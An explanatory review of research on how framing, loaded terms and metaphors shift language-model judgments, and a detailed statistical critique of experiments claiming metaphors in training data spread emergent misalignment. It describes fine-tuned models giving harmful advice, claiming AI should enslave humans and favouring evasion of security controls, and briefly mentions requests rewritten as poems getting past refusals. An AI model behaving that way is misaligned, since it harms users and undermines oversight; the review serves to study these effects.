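The obvious experiment is to give models the Addison report with "beast", "virus" or "problem" and count how often they recommend enforcement, but no published study appears to report such counts. Hu and colleagues come closest. Their paper includes an illustrative figure in which "beast" leads a model to recommend harsher policies and "virus" leads it to recommend more constructive ones, but they give no response rates or neutral control.

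Flusberg and Holmes tested models for human framing effects, including those of figurative framing, and found some but not others. Their abstract gives no numbers and does not list which effects replicated, so metaphor framing may or may not be among them.

Hu and colleagues also ran a small prompt experiment on a model that they had fine-tuned to give harmful advice. They put examples of good advice in the prompt, which tends to correct such a model, and then changed the metaphors in those examples. One example, for someone who wanted visible abs in two weeks, included the line "fitness is a journey, not a two-week sprint". When they changed the journey to a voyage across the Pacific, the share of answers graded as critically harmful rose from 20% to 40%. In another case, they replaced "your body's warning system" with a "check engine light", and the share fell from 40% to 20%.

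They conclude that metaphors can systematically steer the model, but the evidence is weak. They don't report how many questions these percentages are based on, and if there were only ten, each change would amount to two answers. The two starting points also differed by 20 points, at 20% and 40%, before anyone had changed a metaphor. That gap, which may come from different examples, different questions or chance, is as large as the effect of the metaphors.

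Hu and colleagues cite studies in which harmful requests got past a model's safeguards when researchers rewrote them as metaphors or poems. These studies show that a model may fail to refuse a disguised request, which is different from changing its judgment about an issue.

### Loaded terms, named authors and invented stories

The best evidence on single words comes from politically contested terms. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differed only in these terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The questions covered ten topics across the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers preregistered their predictions and put each question to ten models five times. The models answered either on a five-point scale or in free text, which other models scored on the same scale.

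Every model leaned towards the side associated with the term, in both formats. The two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points. Among the seven open-weight models, whose parameters are public, changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs. The rate for three closed models was 4.2%, but they differed widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite switched in at most 0.9%.

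Building a political assumption into the question had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average. For example, one version might mention that immigration puts pressure on public services, and the other that it contributes to economic growth. This kind of rewording is closer to emphasis framing, because the two versions make different claims.

Loaded terms are not exact synonyms either. "Illegal" describes a person's legal status, but it also hints at the user's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested the effect of the user's politics separately by giving models a short biography of the user. The answers given to a self-described liberal and a self-described conservative differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. Some of the effect of a loaded term, and possibly of a metaphor, may therefore come from the model adapting to the user's apparent views.

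Naming a statement's source can change how a model rates it, even if the text stays the same. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 topics. Each statement appeared under ten conditions, one with no author and nine with a named source, such as "a person from China" or another model. When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of a model that rated statements with a model that wrote them.

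Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered Deepseek Reasoner's agreement by 6 points overall, and by 24 points on international relations. On that subject, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by 3, while Mistral's drop was not statistically significant. Deepseek Reasoner gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person", and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. So its scores seem to depend partly on whether the statement suited its supposed author, and not only on whether the model agreed with it.

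*Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) changed the whole story around a decision. It used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A model wrote 100 stories for each combination of topic, setting (real or imaginary) and relationship between the players. Three models then made the decision in each story twice, with the option labels swapped the second time in case they simply preferred "A". There was no neutral story, so the study compares contexts with each other.

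GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases and with enemies in 44%, compared with 54% and 40% for Llama 3.3. It makes sense to trust an ally more, so this difference is not obviously a bias. The effect of the setting is harder to justify. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time when the world was real and 37% when it was imaginary. Its overall cooperation rate was 59% in both worlds, so other contexts must have shifted in the opposite direction. A researcher who had tested only the fifth century would have concluded that imaginary settings make the model less cooperative.

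The largest shift comes from the study with the fewest wordings. Wang and Zhang (2026, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*) asked 82 models from 11 families to take part in an imaginary vote between A and B. Anyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B survive only if enough others do too. One prompt stresses that choosing B is dangerous for the individual, and the other stresses that everyone survives if most people choose B. Over 20 runs per model, the share choosing B was 4.3% with the first prompt and 68.8% with the second.

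Wang and Zhang call the prompts logically equivalent, which is almost true (the second does not cover an exact tie). But the first prompt explicitly states that people who choose A will survive, while readers of the second have to work this out. The models may have responded to that statement rather than to a cooperative frame in general. Because the study used only one text per frame, it cannot separate the two explanations. Even for this one pair of prompts, the effect varied from 10 points for DeepSeek's models to 100 for Mistral's.

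### How much do answers vary without a new frame?

In the invented truancy case, the model recommends officers in 45% of runs with the "enemy" prompt and 30% with the neutral one. Suppose a researcher writes ten neutral versions, using "problem", "issue", "difficulty" and so on. The "enemy" prompt stands out if these give results between 28% and 33%, but not if they range from 20% to 50%. Changing the order of the options or the layout of the prompt can widen the range further.

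Some of the variation appears without any rewording. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models 285 questions about priorities, such as whether to deal first with a dog standing safely in shallow water or an e-book reader that has just fallen in. Each model answered every question four times. On 92% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol never switched sides, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Asking DeepSeek V4 Pro these questions once under each of two frames would therefore produce many reversals that the frames didn't cause.

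van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured several layers of this variation on moral questions. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had four models decide who was at fault. The possible verdicts were the narrator, the other party, everyone, no one, or not enough information.

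| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 4–13% disagreement, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail, or one sentence added or removed | 7.5% of verdicts changed |
| The narrator's point of view and the forum's typical language | 24.3% of verdicts changed |
| The order or placement of the instructions | 67.6% agreement between versions |

Trivial edits changed verdicts about as often as repeating the same prompt did. Changing the point of view changed them much more often, although the conflict was the same. Retelling a confession in the third person may change how honest or self-critical the narrator seems, so some of these reversals could be reasonable. A verdict that changes because the model had to give its explanation first is harder to defend. The last row of the table comes from a smaller sample with equal numbers of cases for each of four verdicts.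 That sample may contain a larger share of ambiguous cases than the full set, so its figure is not directly comparable with the others.

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few framing studies that include a paraphrase control. It covers moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Another model reworded the scenarios or options to add three kinds of frame. Value frames retold the scenario to emphasize particular values, so a post with a harmful ideology might become "a contested idea raising an open debate". Time frames stressed short-term or long-term consequences. Vividness frames made an option more concrete, for example by changing "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". The control paraphrases changed the words without adding a frame.

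The table shows how often each version changed the model's choice between two options, averaged over the scenarios. The paraphrase figures differ between rows because, for each frame, the researchers paraphrased the part of the text that the frame had altered.

| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B: frame / paraphrase | Mistral 7B: frame / paraphrase | Qwen2.5 7B: frame / paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
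| Time | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Vividness | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

All three frames would appear to change the models' choices if there were no paraphrases for comparison. Compared with the paraphrases, vividness has no visible effect on how often choices change, and the effect of time shrinks to about 7 points for two of the models. The abstract's main figure, an average flip rate of 28.6%, matches the overall result for Llama, and paraphrases alone changed about 20% of that model's choices.

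The value frames exceed the baseline by 15 to 26 points, but it is less clear how much of this comes from presentation alone. Hwang and colleagues describe the facts as unchanged, and the texts scored highly on an automated check of this. But replacing "harmful ideology" with "contested idea" changes what the model is told and gives it less reason to remove the post.

The direction of the frames also affects the comparison. Hwang and colleagues recorded which option the model preferred, then designed each frame to favour the other one, while the paraphrases favoured neither. A choice that was already close to 50–50 will change fairly often after a neutral paraphrase and more often after a push towards the other option. The difference is a real framing effect, but the flip rates do not show whether the same frame would strengthen a choice it supported. The time frames also relied on the assumption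 that stressing immediate consequences makes an option more attractive. On moral dilemmas, these frames changed fewer of Llama's and Mistral's choices than paraphrases did (11.5% against 15.5% for Llama), so the assumption may not hold there.

These were small models from 2024, although the paper reports similar patterns in larger and closed ones. The vividness result is relevant to metaphor because readers found the extended crime metaphors more vivid than literal text. If vividness alone rarely changes a model's choice, it is unlikely to explain why a metaphor has a large effect.

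Measuring the bias shift across many pairs also helps deal with background variation, because random changes tend to cancel out. The consistent lean that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found is therefore convincing even though they had no paraphrase control. Their reversal rates are less reliable. Qwen 3.6 contradicted itself across identical runs on 10.9% of the multiple-choice terminology items, so some reversals between terms may be ordinary inconsistency. In free text, the reversal rate for the open-weight models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model scored the answers.

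Li and colleagues used controls that separate meaning from wording, although they edited the model's reasoning rather than the user's prompt. Adding the rule that people or animals come before property made four models 19 to 38 percentage points more likely to deal with the person or animal first. Adding factual reminders about the situation shifted choices by only 0.7 to 5.2 points, in favour of the object. In three Qwen models that had come up with such a rule themselves, neutralising it lowered the rate of putting the person or animal first by 10 to 15 points, while paraphrasing it did not. So the models' choices depended on the rule's content, not on its exact words or the presence of extra text.

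### Could models be repeating famous results?

Many articles and textbooks describe psychology's best-known experiments, often with their results. A model trained on them may reproduce the human pattern because the prompt matches an experiment in its training data. This could well be true of the crime study, since the Addison report and news stories about the "beast" and "virus" metaphors are online.

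Early work shows the problem. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) gave GPT-3 versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, which offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the chance of saving everyone was about one in three, as in the original, GPT-3 rarely chose the gamble if the options mentioned lives saved, and chose it more often if they mentioned deaths. At higher probabilities, it tended to gamble under both descriptions. This could mean that it had learned the famous version. But better odds also make the gamble a better choice, as the paper notes, so changing the numbers does not isolate the effect of recall.

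Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, separated the two possibilities more carefully. He gave gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the disease problem and an invented problem about failures in a supply network. Each prompt either named the psychological effect under study or presented the problem as a routine task. The effect is the gap between how often the model chose the certain option when the text described gains and when it described losses.

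| Scenario | Effect not named | Effect named |
|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak (textbook) | 2 points | 62 points |
| Supply network (invented) | 2 points | 79 points |

In people, the gap is about 50 points. Unless the prompt named the effect, the model almost always chose the certain option, however the text described it. So even if the model recognised the textbook scenario, that was not enough to produce the human pattern. A preference that strong could also hide a weak framing effect.

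The larger gap in the invented scenario is evidence that the model was not simply repeating published percentages. The expected result of a framing experiment may still have influenced its answers. Adding a sentence that described the model as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others reversed the named effect in both scenarios. Bose used only one textbook scenario and one invented one, so the difference between 62 and 79 points may be specific to those texts.

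Bose's conformity experiment shows a pattern closer to recall in one model. In Solomon Asch's original study, people judged the length of lines after several others had given the same wrong answer, and about a third of them went along with the group. Bose told Llama 3.3 70B that it was taking part in a replication and that it valued group harmony. It then followed the group in 46% of trials with lines but only 4% with invented symbols. In the same test, gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 97% of trials with lines and 86% with symbols, which suggests something more general than recall.

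New material makes recall less likely, but models can still recognise a familiar structure. Robinson and Burden's stories were all new and did not state the payoffs as numbers, yet the models often identified the Prisoner's Dilemma in their explanations. When they did, their decisions varied between contexts just as much as when they did not, so the context effect does not depend on the models failing to recognise the game.

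A similar test for metaphor could use an issue that no famous experiment has covered, such as a growing number of abandoned boats in a harbour town. One report would call the boats a weed choking the harbour, and another would call them rust eating away at it. The weed metaphor suggests clearing the boats out, while the rust metaphor suggests regular upkeep and helping owners with repairs. A norming study would first check that people draw these conclusions. The researcher would then compare the effect of this pair with that of "beast" and "virus" in the Addison report.

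If only the Addison report produced an effect, the model might well be recalling Thibodeau and Boroditsky's results, though crime might also be an unusually suitable topic. If the boats also produced an effect, recall could not be the whole explanation. The model would still have learned from human writing that people pull up weeds, but any metaphor needs some such association to work.

### From changed answers to changed values

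Macmillan-Scott and colleagues provide good evidence for the second of the four claims set out at the start, that a frame changes judgments across many questions. Loaded terms shifted the average answer in the expected direction on each of ten topics, from 0.28 points on immigration to 1.10 on the war in Gaza. The shift remained significant for all 20 combinations of model and answer format when the analysis allowed for similar answers within a topic. No study has shown anything comparable for metaphors.

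These results do not establish a value shift. Opposite terms moved the same model in opposite directions, which suggests a stable tendency to follow the wording rather than a new political position. Averaged over terms and assumptions, wording that favoured one side moved answers 0.74 points from the models' answers to ordinary survey questions, while wording that favoured the other side moved them only 0.23 points. The models may have had a leaning that made them easier to move in one direction. On the multiple-choice questions, changing a term affected how strongly Claude Haiku 5.5 supported a position but almost never which side it took, so the underlying value seems to have survived the rewording.

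The format of the question also matters. In the open-weight models, multiple-choice and free-text answers to matched prompts fell on the same side in only 70.6% of cases. None of these studies checked whether a shift remained after the frame was removed. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues note that their single exchanges cannot show how a model adapts during a long conversation or with persistent memory. A frame could affect new conversations with neutral wording only if it were part of the model's training.

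## Do metaphors in training data spread misalignment?

Hu and colleagues tested whether metaphors in training data affect a model's later behaviour. They report that training on poetry made harmful behaviour spread more readily from medicine to other subjects, and that hiding the metaphors in harmful medical advice made it spread less. Some of these differences are far too large to come from the choice of test questions, but the models also differed in ways other than metaphor.

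### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, and even claimed that AI should enslave humans, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al.) reports that giving the model an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a security lesson, prevented the effect, so it does not follow from the code alone.

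How often the behaviour appears depends on the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate of about 20% came from eight questions chosen because they gave interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each. Two models became broadly misaligned both times and three only once. All 12 became misaligned when trained on harmful medical advice.

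Researchers disagree about why training a model on harmful text about one subject makes it behave badly on others. One explanation is that the model picks up a "bad persona", which then affects everything it writes. Hu and colleagues could not reproduce the evidence for this outside OpenAI's models, and they propose that metaphors spread the behaviour between subjects. Their example is "bypass", which literally means to go around a physical obstacle. If harmful medical advice uses the word metaphorically, a model trained on it may also become more likely to recommend evading security controls. They predict that the behaviour will spread further if the harmful text contains more metaphors.

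The crime experiments tested a different hypothesis, that "beast" and "virus" push readers towards different policies. Hu and colleagues count metaphors of every kind, whatever they suggest. So even if the crime results had replicated perfectly, they would give little reason to expect this effect in a model.

### Poetry before the harmful advice

In the first experiment, Hu and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, by training it to predict the text of about 42,700 poems unrelated to medicine. They then fine-tuned it on harmful medical advice for 10 epochs, or passes through the data. They also fine-tuned a comparison model on the medical advice, without training it on the poems.

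Both models then answered questions about security (such as how to store passwords on a shared library computer), law, and topics from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Another copy of Qwen3 graded the harmfulness of each answer on a five-level scale. Answers in the top two levels, "major" and "critical", counted as misaligned. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, training it for two epochs on harmful legal advice.

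| Model and test questions | Misaligned without poetry | Misaligned with poetry |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 13.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, security | 24.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, law | 23.8% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, TruthfulQA | 34.5% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, security | 7.0% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, medicine | 24.4% | 33.8% |

The increases are large and appear in both models. But the comparison models got no extra text in place of the poems, so the cause could be the metaphors, something else about poetry (such as its line breaks, unusual vocabulary or emotional subjects), or more training on any text.

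Training on harmless data can weaken a model's safe behaviour. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), two 7-billion-parameter models complied with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on ordinary maths, sentiment or programming data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found some broad misalignment even after training a model on the highest-voted answers from a chemistry forum, though the most downvoted answers caused more. But in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), misalignment rates stayed about the same through further training on benign tasks. It is therefore unclear whether extra text alone would have affected Qwen3-32B. Hu and colleagues could have found out by giving the comparison model the same amount of literal prose.

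### What is left when the metaphors are hidden?

Hu and colleagues did run a test that partly fills this gap. They hid the metaphors they had detected in the poems, trained a model on what was left, and then fine-tuned it on the harmful advice as before. On security questions, the misalignment rates were:

- 7.0% without poetry
- 12.9% with masked poetry
- 16.4% with full poetry

The full poems raised the rate by 9.4 points and the masked poems by 5.9, so about 63% of the rise remained without the detected metaphors:

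share remaining = (12.9 − 7.0) / (16.4 − 7.0) = 5.9 / 9.4 ≈ 0.63

The data are too imprecise to attribute about a third of the effect to metaphors and the rest to other features of poetry or the extra training. Hu and colleagues report no margins of error, so the margins here come from a separate calculation. With 400 questions per model, the 3.5-point difference between masked and full poetry has a 95% margin of error of about 4.9 points, so it could be due to chance. The interval for the share of the effect that remains after masking runs from about 20% to just over 100%.

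Even a precise figure of 63% would be hard to interpret, because the detector misses many metaphors. On VUA20, a set of texts in which people have labelled the metaphors, it found only 45% of them. If it did equally well on the poems, more than half of their metaphors remained. If every metaphor also contributed equally and nothing else about the poems mattered, hiding 45% of the metaphors would leave 55% of the rise, which is close to the result. The test is therefore consistent with metaphors causing all of the effect or none of it.

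### Masking the harmful advice itself

The second main experiment has a better control. Hu and colleagues used Qwen3 to find the metaphors in 19,000 harmful medical answers, giving it a definition and 36 worked examples. It marked 49,772, or between two and three per answer on average. They hid these in one copy of the data. In a second copy, the random-mask control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens (words or parts of words). They then trained a model on each copy.

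Hiding words makes any text harder to learn from, so without the control, misalignment might fall only because the model learned less. The control has the same number of gaps, so the amount of missing text cannot explain a difference between the two models.

The margins below again come from a separate calculation, which treats each percentage as a share of 400 questions on security or law, or 500 on TruthfulQA. For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, each based on *n* questions, the standard error of the gap is:

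SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For Qwen3-32B on security questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.471 × 0.529/400 + 0.288 × 0.712/400) ≈ 0.034. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 6.6 percentage points.

| Model and test questions | Random tokens hidden | Metaphors hidden | Gap and 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, security | 47.1% | 28.8% | 18.3 ± 6.6 |
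| Qwen3-32B, law | 28.0% | 19.3% | 8.7 ± 5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 18.3% | 15.7% | 2.6 ± 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, security | 37.0% | 35.2% | 1.8 ± 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, TruthfulQA | 50.8% | 46.0% | 4.8 ± 6.2 |

The choice of questions is very unlikely to explain Qwen's 18.3-point gap on security, and unlikely to explain its gap on law. The other gaps in the table are within the margin, as is a third DeepSeek gap of 2.8 points. Hu and colleagues describe the results as consistent across models and datasets. The direction is consistent, but only Qwen's results on security and law are clear evidence of a difference.

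They also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to metaphors. On security questions, the gap for Qwen, the larger model, exceeds DeepSeek's by more than sampling error, but on TruthfulQA DeepSeek had the larger gap. The poetry experiment is also inconclusive. Poetry added more percentage points to Qwen's misalignment rate on security questions, but it multiplied the rate by 2.2 in Qwen and 2.3 in DeepSeek. The two models also come from different families and were trained differently, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

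### What else did the mask remove?

The random-mask control matches the number of hidden tokens, but not their importance. Suppose a harmful answer tells a patient to "power through the chest pain and skip the scan". Hiding "power through" removes much of the bad advice. A random mask is just as likely to hide "the" or "and", which leaves the advice intact. If metaphors tend to be verbs, nouns and adjectives that carry the meaning, hiding them will weaken the training effect more than hiding random tokens, whether or not metaphor has any special power to spread misalignment.

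The detector adds to this problem, because about half of what it marked in the labelled texts was not metaphorical (its precision was 49%). It also marks whole phrases. In one example in its instructions, the correct answer is "attacked my argument", although only "attacked" is a metaphor. Hu and colleagues reasonably argue that missed metaphors make their test conservative, because a better detector would have produced a larger gap. But they also say that high precision matters, because masking literal words would introduce other differences. By that standard 49% is low, even though the detector was the best of those they compared. A fairer control would hide literal words of the same type and importance.

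It is also unclear whether hiding metaphors reduced misalignment compared with the intact text. An earlier version of the paper gives the masking experiment the same settings as the poetry experiment, which would mean 10 epochs. After 10 epochs on the intact medical data, Qwen's misalignment rate on security questions was 24.5%, lower than with either mask. If the masked models also trained for 10 epochs, hiding random tokens nearly doubled misalignment and hiding metaphors raised it slightly. But the appendix gives a rate of 47.1% after 20 epochs on the intact data, the same as with the random mask. If the masked models trained for 20 epochs, random masking made no difference and hiding metaphors reduced misalignment by 18 percentage points.

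### The length of training and the luck of one run

Qwen's misalignment on security questions rose with training, from 2.27% after one epoch to 11.4% after five, 24.5% after 10 and 47.1% after 20. Anything that changes how quickly a model learns the medical data will therefore change its score at a fixed stopping point. With poetry, Qwen reached 53.8% in 10 epochs, more than it reached in 20 without poetry.

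Hu and colleagues say that poetry "accelerates" the spread of misalignment, and poetry may literally speed up the process. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that broad misalignment increased as training loss fell (loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text). Poetry might help a model fit the harmful medical advice faster, while hidden metaphors might slow it down. To find out whether metaphors make misalignment spread further, rather than just faster, researchers would need to compare models that had learned the advice equally well, not models that had made the same number of passes through it.

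Timing matters in other models too. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code, those that became misaligned had already learned, on average, 93% of the coding task. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment was absent at step 8 of 40 and clear by the end. With medical data, however, misalignment appeared while the models were still learning the task.

Chance also affects training. A training seed sets the random starting conditions of a run, so the same data can produce different models with different seeds. Hu and colleagues don't report repeating the training with other seeds, in either the main text or the appendices. The margins in the table cover only the choice of questions, not how much the rates would change if someone trained the same models again.

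That variation can be large. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, insecure code lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's alignment score by 3.06 points on a 10-point scale with one seed and 4.42 with the other, compared with secure code. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training on a response style increased stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points with three seeds. Testing the same trained model twice changed its score by only 0.013 points, so a very stable measurement can still poorly estimate the effect of training.

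Zhang and colleagues' results are more reassuring. They trained one model on risky financial advice with a range of learning schedules. When they measured alignment with 320 questions, runs that had learned the data better scored at most about two points higher, on a 100-point scale, than runs that had learned it less well. With 24 questions, that gap reached about 16 points, even though the model answered each question many times.

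Without repeated runs, we can only ask how much run-to-run variation it would take to explain Hu and colleagues' results. If misalignment rates had a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, two identically trained models could differ by about 14 points by chance. Qwen's 18.3-point gap on security would exceed that, but its 8.7-point gap on law would not. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the difference could reach about 28 points, and only Qwen's poetry results would exceed it.

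### Checking the grader by hand

The grader was itself a Qwen3 model and was instructed to judge the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Misalignment in these experiments therefore means reasoning that a related model judged harmful. What a user would see might differ from that reasoning, and a person might rate the reasoning differently.

To check this, Hu and colleagues graded 200 pieces of reasoning by hand, 100 from each masking condition. Their counts support the main result more strongly than the grader's scores do.

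| Rated "major" or "critical" | Random tokens hidden | Metaphors hidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By human annotators | 66 of 100 | 37 of 100 | 29 points |
| By the Qwen3 grader | 54 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 12 points |

The grader made different mistakes in the two conditions. With random masking, it missed 13 of the 66 severe cases and wrongly flagged one other. With metaphors hidden, it missed only two of 37 but wrongly flagged seven. Both patterns make the gap between conditions smaller than in the human annotations, so grader bias is not a good explanation for it.

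With 100 cases per condition, the human gap of 29 points has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is consistent with the 18-point gap on the full set of security questions. The researchers annotated the texts themselves and do not say whether they knew which model had produced each one. Judging harm is also partly subjective. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a separate study, reports a correlation of only 0.60 between human scores and those of GPT-5.4. The human annotation rules out one problem with the masking result, but it cannot show whether the masked metaphors mattered because they were metaphors.

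### Do metaphors also help undo the damage?

A small amount of good training data can make a misaligned model behave better (re-alignment). Hu and colleagues tested whether metaphors affect re-alignment too. They trained a misaligned Qwen3-32B on 10, 50 or 100 examples of good medical advice, with either the metaphors or random tokens hidden, and measured how many of its answers were still "critical".

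| Good examples | Critical answers, random tokens hidden | Critical answers, metaphors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 25% |
| 50 | 14% | 16% |
| 100 | 9% | 10% |

Hiding metaphors seems to make good examples less effective, but the difference is small except with 10 examples. Hu and colleagues describe that difference as a 47% increase, which is 8 percentage points. Its significance depends on the number of test questions. The margin of error would be about 6 points with 400 questions and about 11 with 100. The result could also depend heavily on which 10 examples were used.

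Hu and colleagues argue that metaphors help both good and bad behaviour spread. But the same results would appear if masking metaphors simply removed more meaning than random masking. The model would then learn less harm from bad advice and less caution from good advice, so the re-alignment test doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

Re-alignment is also sensitive to features that have nothing to do with metaphor. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Misalignment fell sharply after 40 safe examples, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent speed and permanence of the recovery largely disappeared. Length should not explain a difference between two masked versions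 of the same examples, but the study shows how easily the effect of a surface feature can be mistaken for a change in values.

Hu and colleagues also tried to re-align the model with examples in the prompt, in the small experiment described in the previous section. They chose questions to which the model had previously given only critical answers. Some improvement is likely by chance alone when the model answers these questions again, so even the two starting rates, 20% and 40%, are hard to interpret.

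In another comparison, letting the model reason before answering reduced critical answers from 36.7% to 13.3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that metaphors in the reasoning probably caused the drop, but the comparison didn't vary how metaphorical the reasoning was.

### Looking inside the model

If metaphors carry harmful behaviour from one subject to another, hiding them should affect the parts of the model involved in misalignment across subjects. Hu and colleagues looked for this effect with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They compared the features before and after training on harmful medical advice and picked out those most closely linked to misaligned answers.

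The researchers called a feature global if it was linked to misalignment in medicine and in other subjects, and local if it was linked to misalignment only in medicine. The global features included evading detection, everyday safety advice and high-stakes situations. One of the local features concerned extreme health regimes. Another group of features reflected style, such as adding a "Note:" to an answer.

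Hiding metaphors led to a smaller increase in the global features than hiding random tokens did. The local and stylistic features increased more or fluctuated slightly. This is some evidence that hiding metaphors didn't simply make the model learn less about everything, since that would probably have weakened the local features too.

It is not independent evidence that metaphors cause the spread, though, because Hu and colleagues selected the global features for their link to misalignment across subjects. Those features should change less in a model that is less misaligned across subjects, whatever the reason. The feature for evading detection seems to influence behaviour directly, since increasing it made the original model's answers more misaligned. But changing it did not significantly reduce misalignment in a model already trained on harmful advice.

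Hu and colleagues also used the features to predict whether an answer would be misaligned before the model wrote it. With 50 features, their detector was right for 80 of 100 test questions. Half of the 100 questions led to misaligned answers, so guessing would have been right about 50 times. The detector had been right for 94% of the questions used to build it. It could be useful for monitoring models, but it would work equally well if the misalignment had spread for reasons unrelated to metaphor.

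### Other explanations and later research

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the poetry or masking experiments, a reply, or a test of the metaphor hypothesis on newer models. Research on emergent misalignment in general has continued, and it offers a competing account of why harmful behaviour spreads.

Li and colleagues trained several models, including the newer Qwen3.5-27B, on harmful data. They could predict which new questions would draw harmful answers from how similar the original model's internal activity was on those questions and on the training data. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so answers to more distant questions tended to be less harmful.

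The format of the data also had a large effect. When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Hu and colleagues' medical, legal and security questions are all requests for advice, so this shared format may explain part of the apparent spread of misalignment between subjects.

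The two masked versions had the same format, so a shared format can't explain the gap between them. Metaphors might even help make texts on different subjects similar inside a model. Researchers could test this by measuring whether hiding metaphors moves the medical data further from the security questions than hiding equally important literal words does. Li and colleagues did not examine metaphors, so their results neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis.

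Other researchers have begun to overstate the finding. Schreiber and Goldstein list metaphorical language in training data among the narrow interventions sufficient to activate broad misalignment. But in all of Hu and colleagues' main comparisons, the models also trained on thousands of harmful answers. The poems and masks changed how much misalignment followed from that training, and none of the results shows that metaphors in otherwise harmless text would cause it.

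## What other evidence is there that wording in training data changes model behaviour?

Hu and colleagues hid metaphors inside harmful training answers. Other researchers have left such answers unchanged and edited the text around them, usually the user's request or the system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation). Some of these edits almost eliminated broad misalignment on standard tests. But the added text told the model what the user wanted, what was allowed or how the assistant behaves, without using metaphor.

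### The same code, requested for a class

In the first research on emergent misalignment, including an innocent reason for writing insecure code prevented the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes this control condition and runs it again. In the main dataset, a user asks for help with a programming task and the assistant writes code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. In the educational version, the assistant's replies are identical, but the user asks for insecure code and gives a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure coding. The original researchers suggested that a well-meaning assistant would also write insecure code for a teacher, so the educational data gives the model no reason to infer malice.

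The two requests differ in meaning as well as wording. An assistant that supplies a flawed example on request is being helpful, whereas giving the same reply while hiding the flaw from the user would be deceptive.

Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the educational data, each with a different seed. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But when the researchers put the same questions inside a note about preparing materials for a class, an average of 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either version. In GPT-4o, only 0.3% of answers were misaligned with the classroom note.

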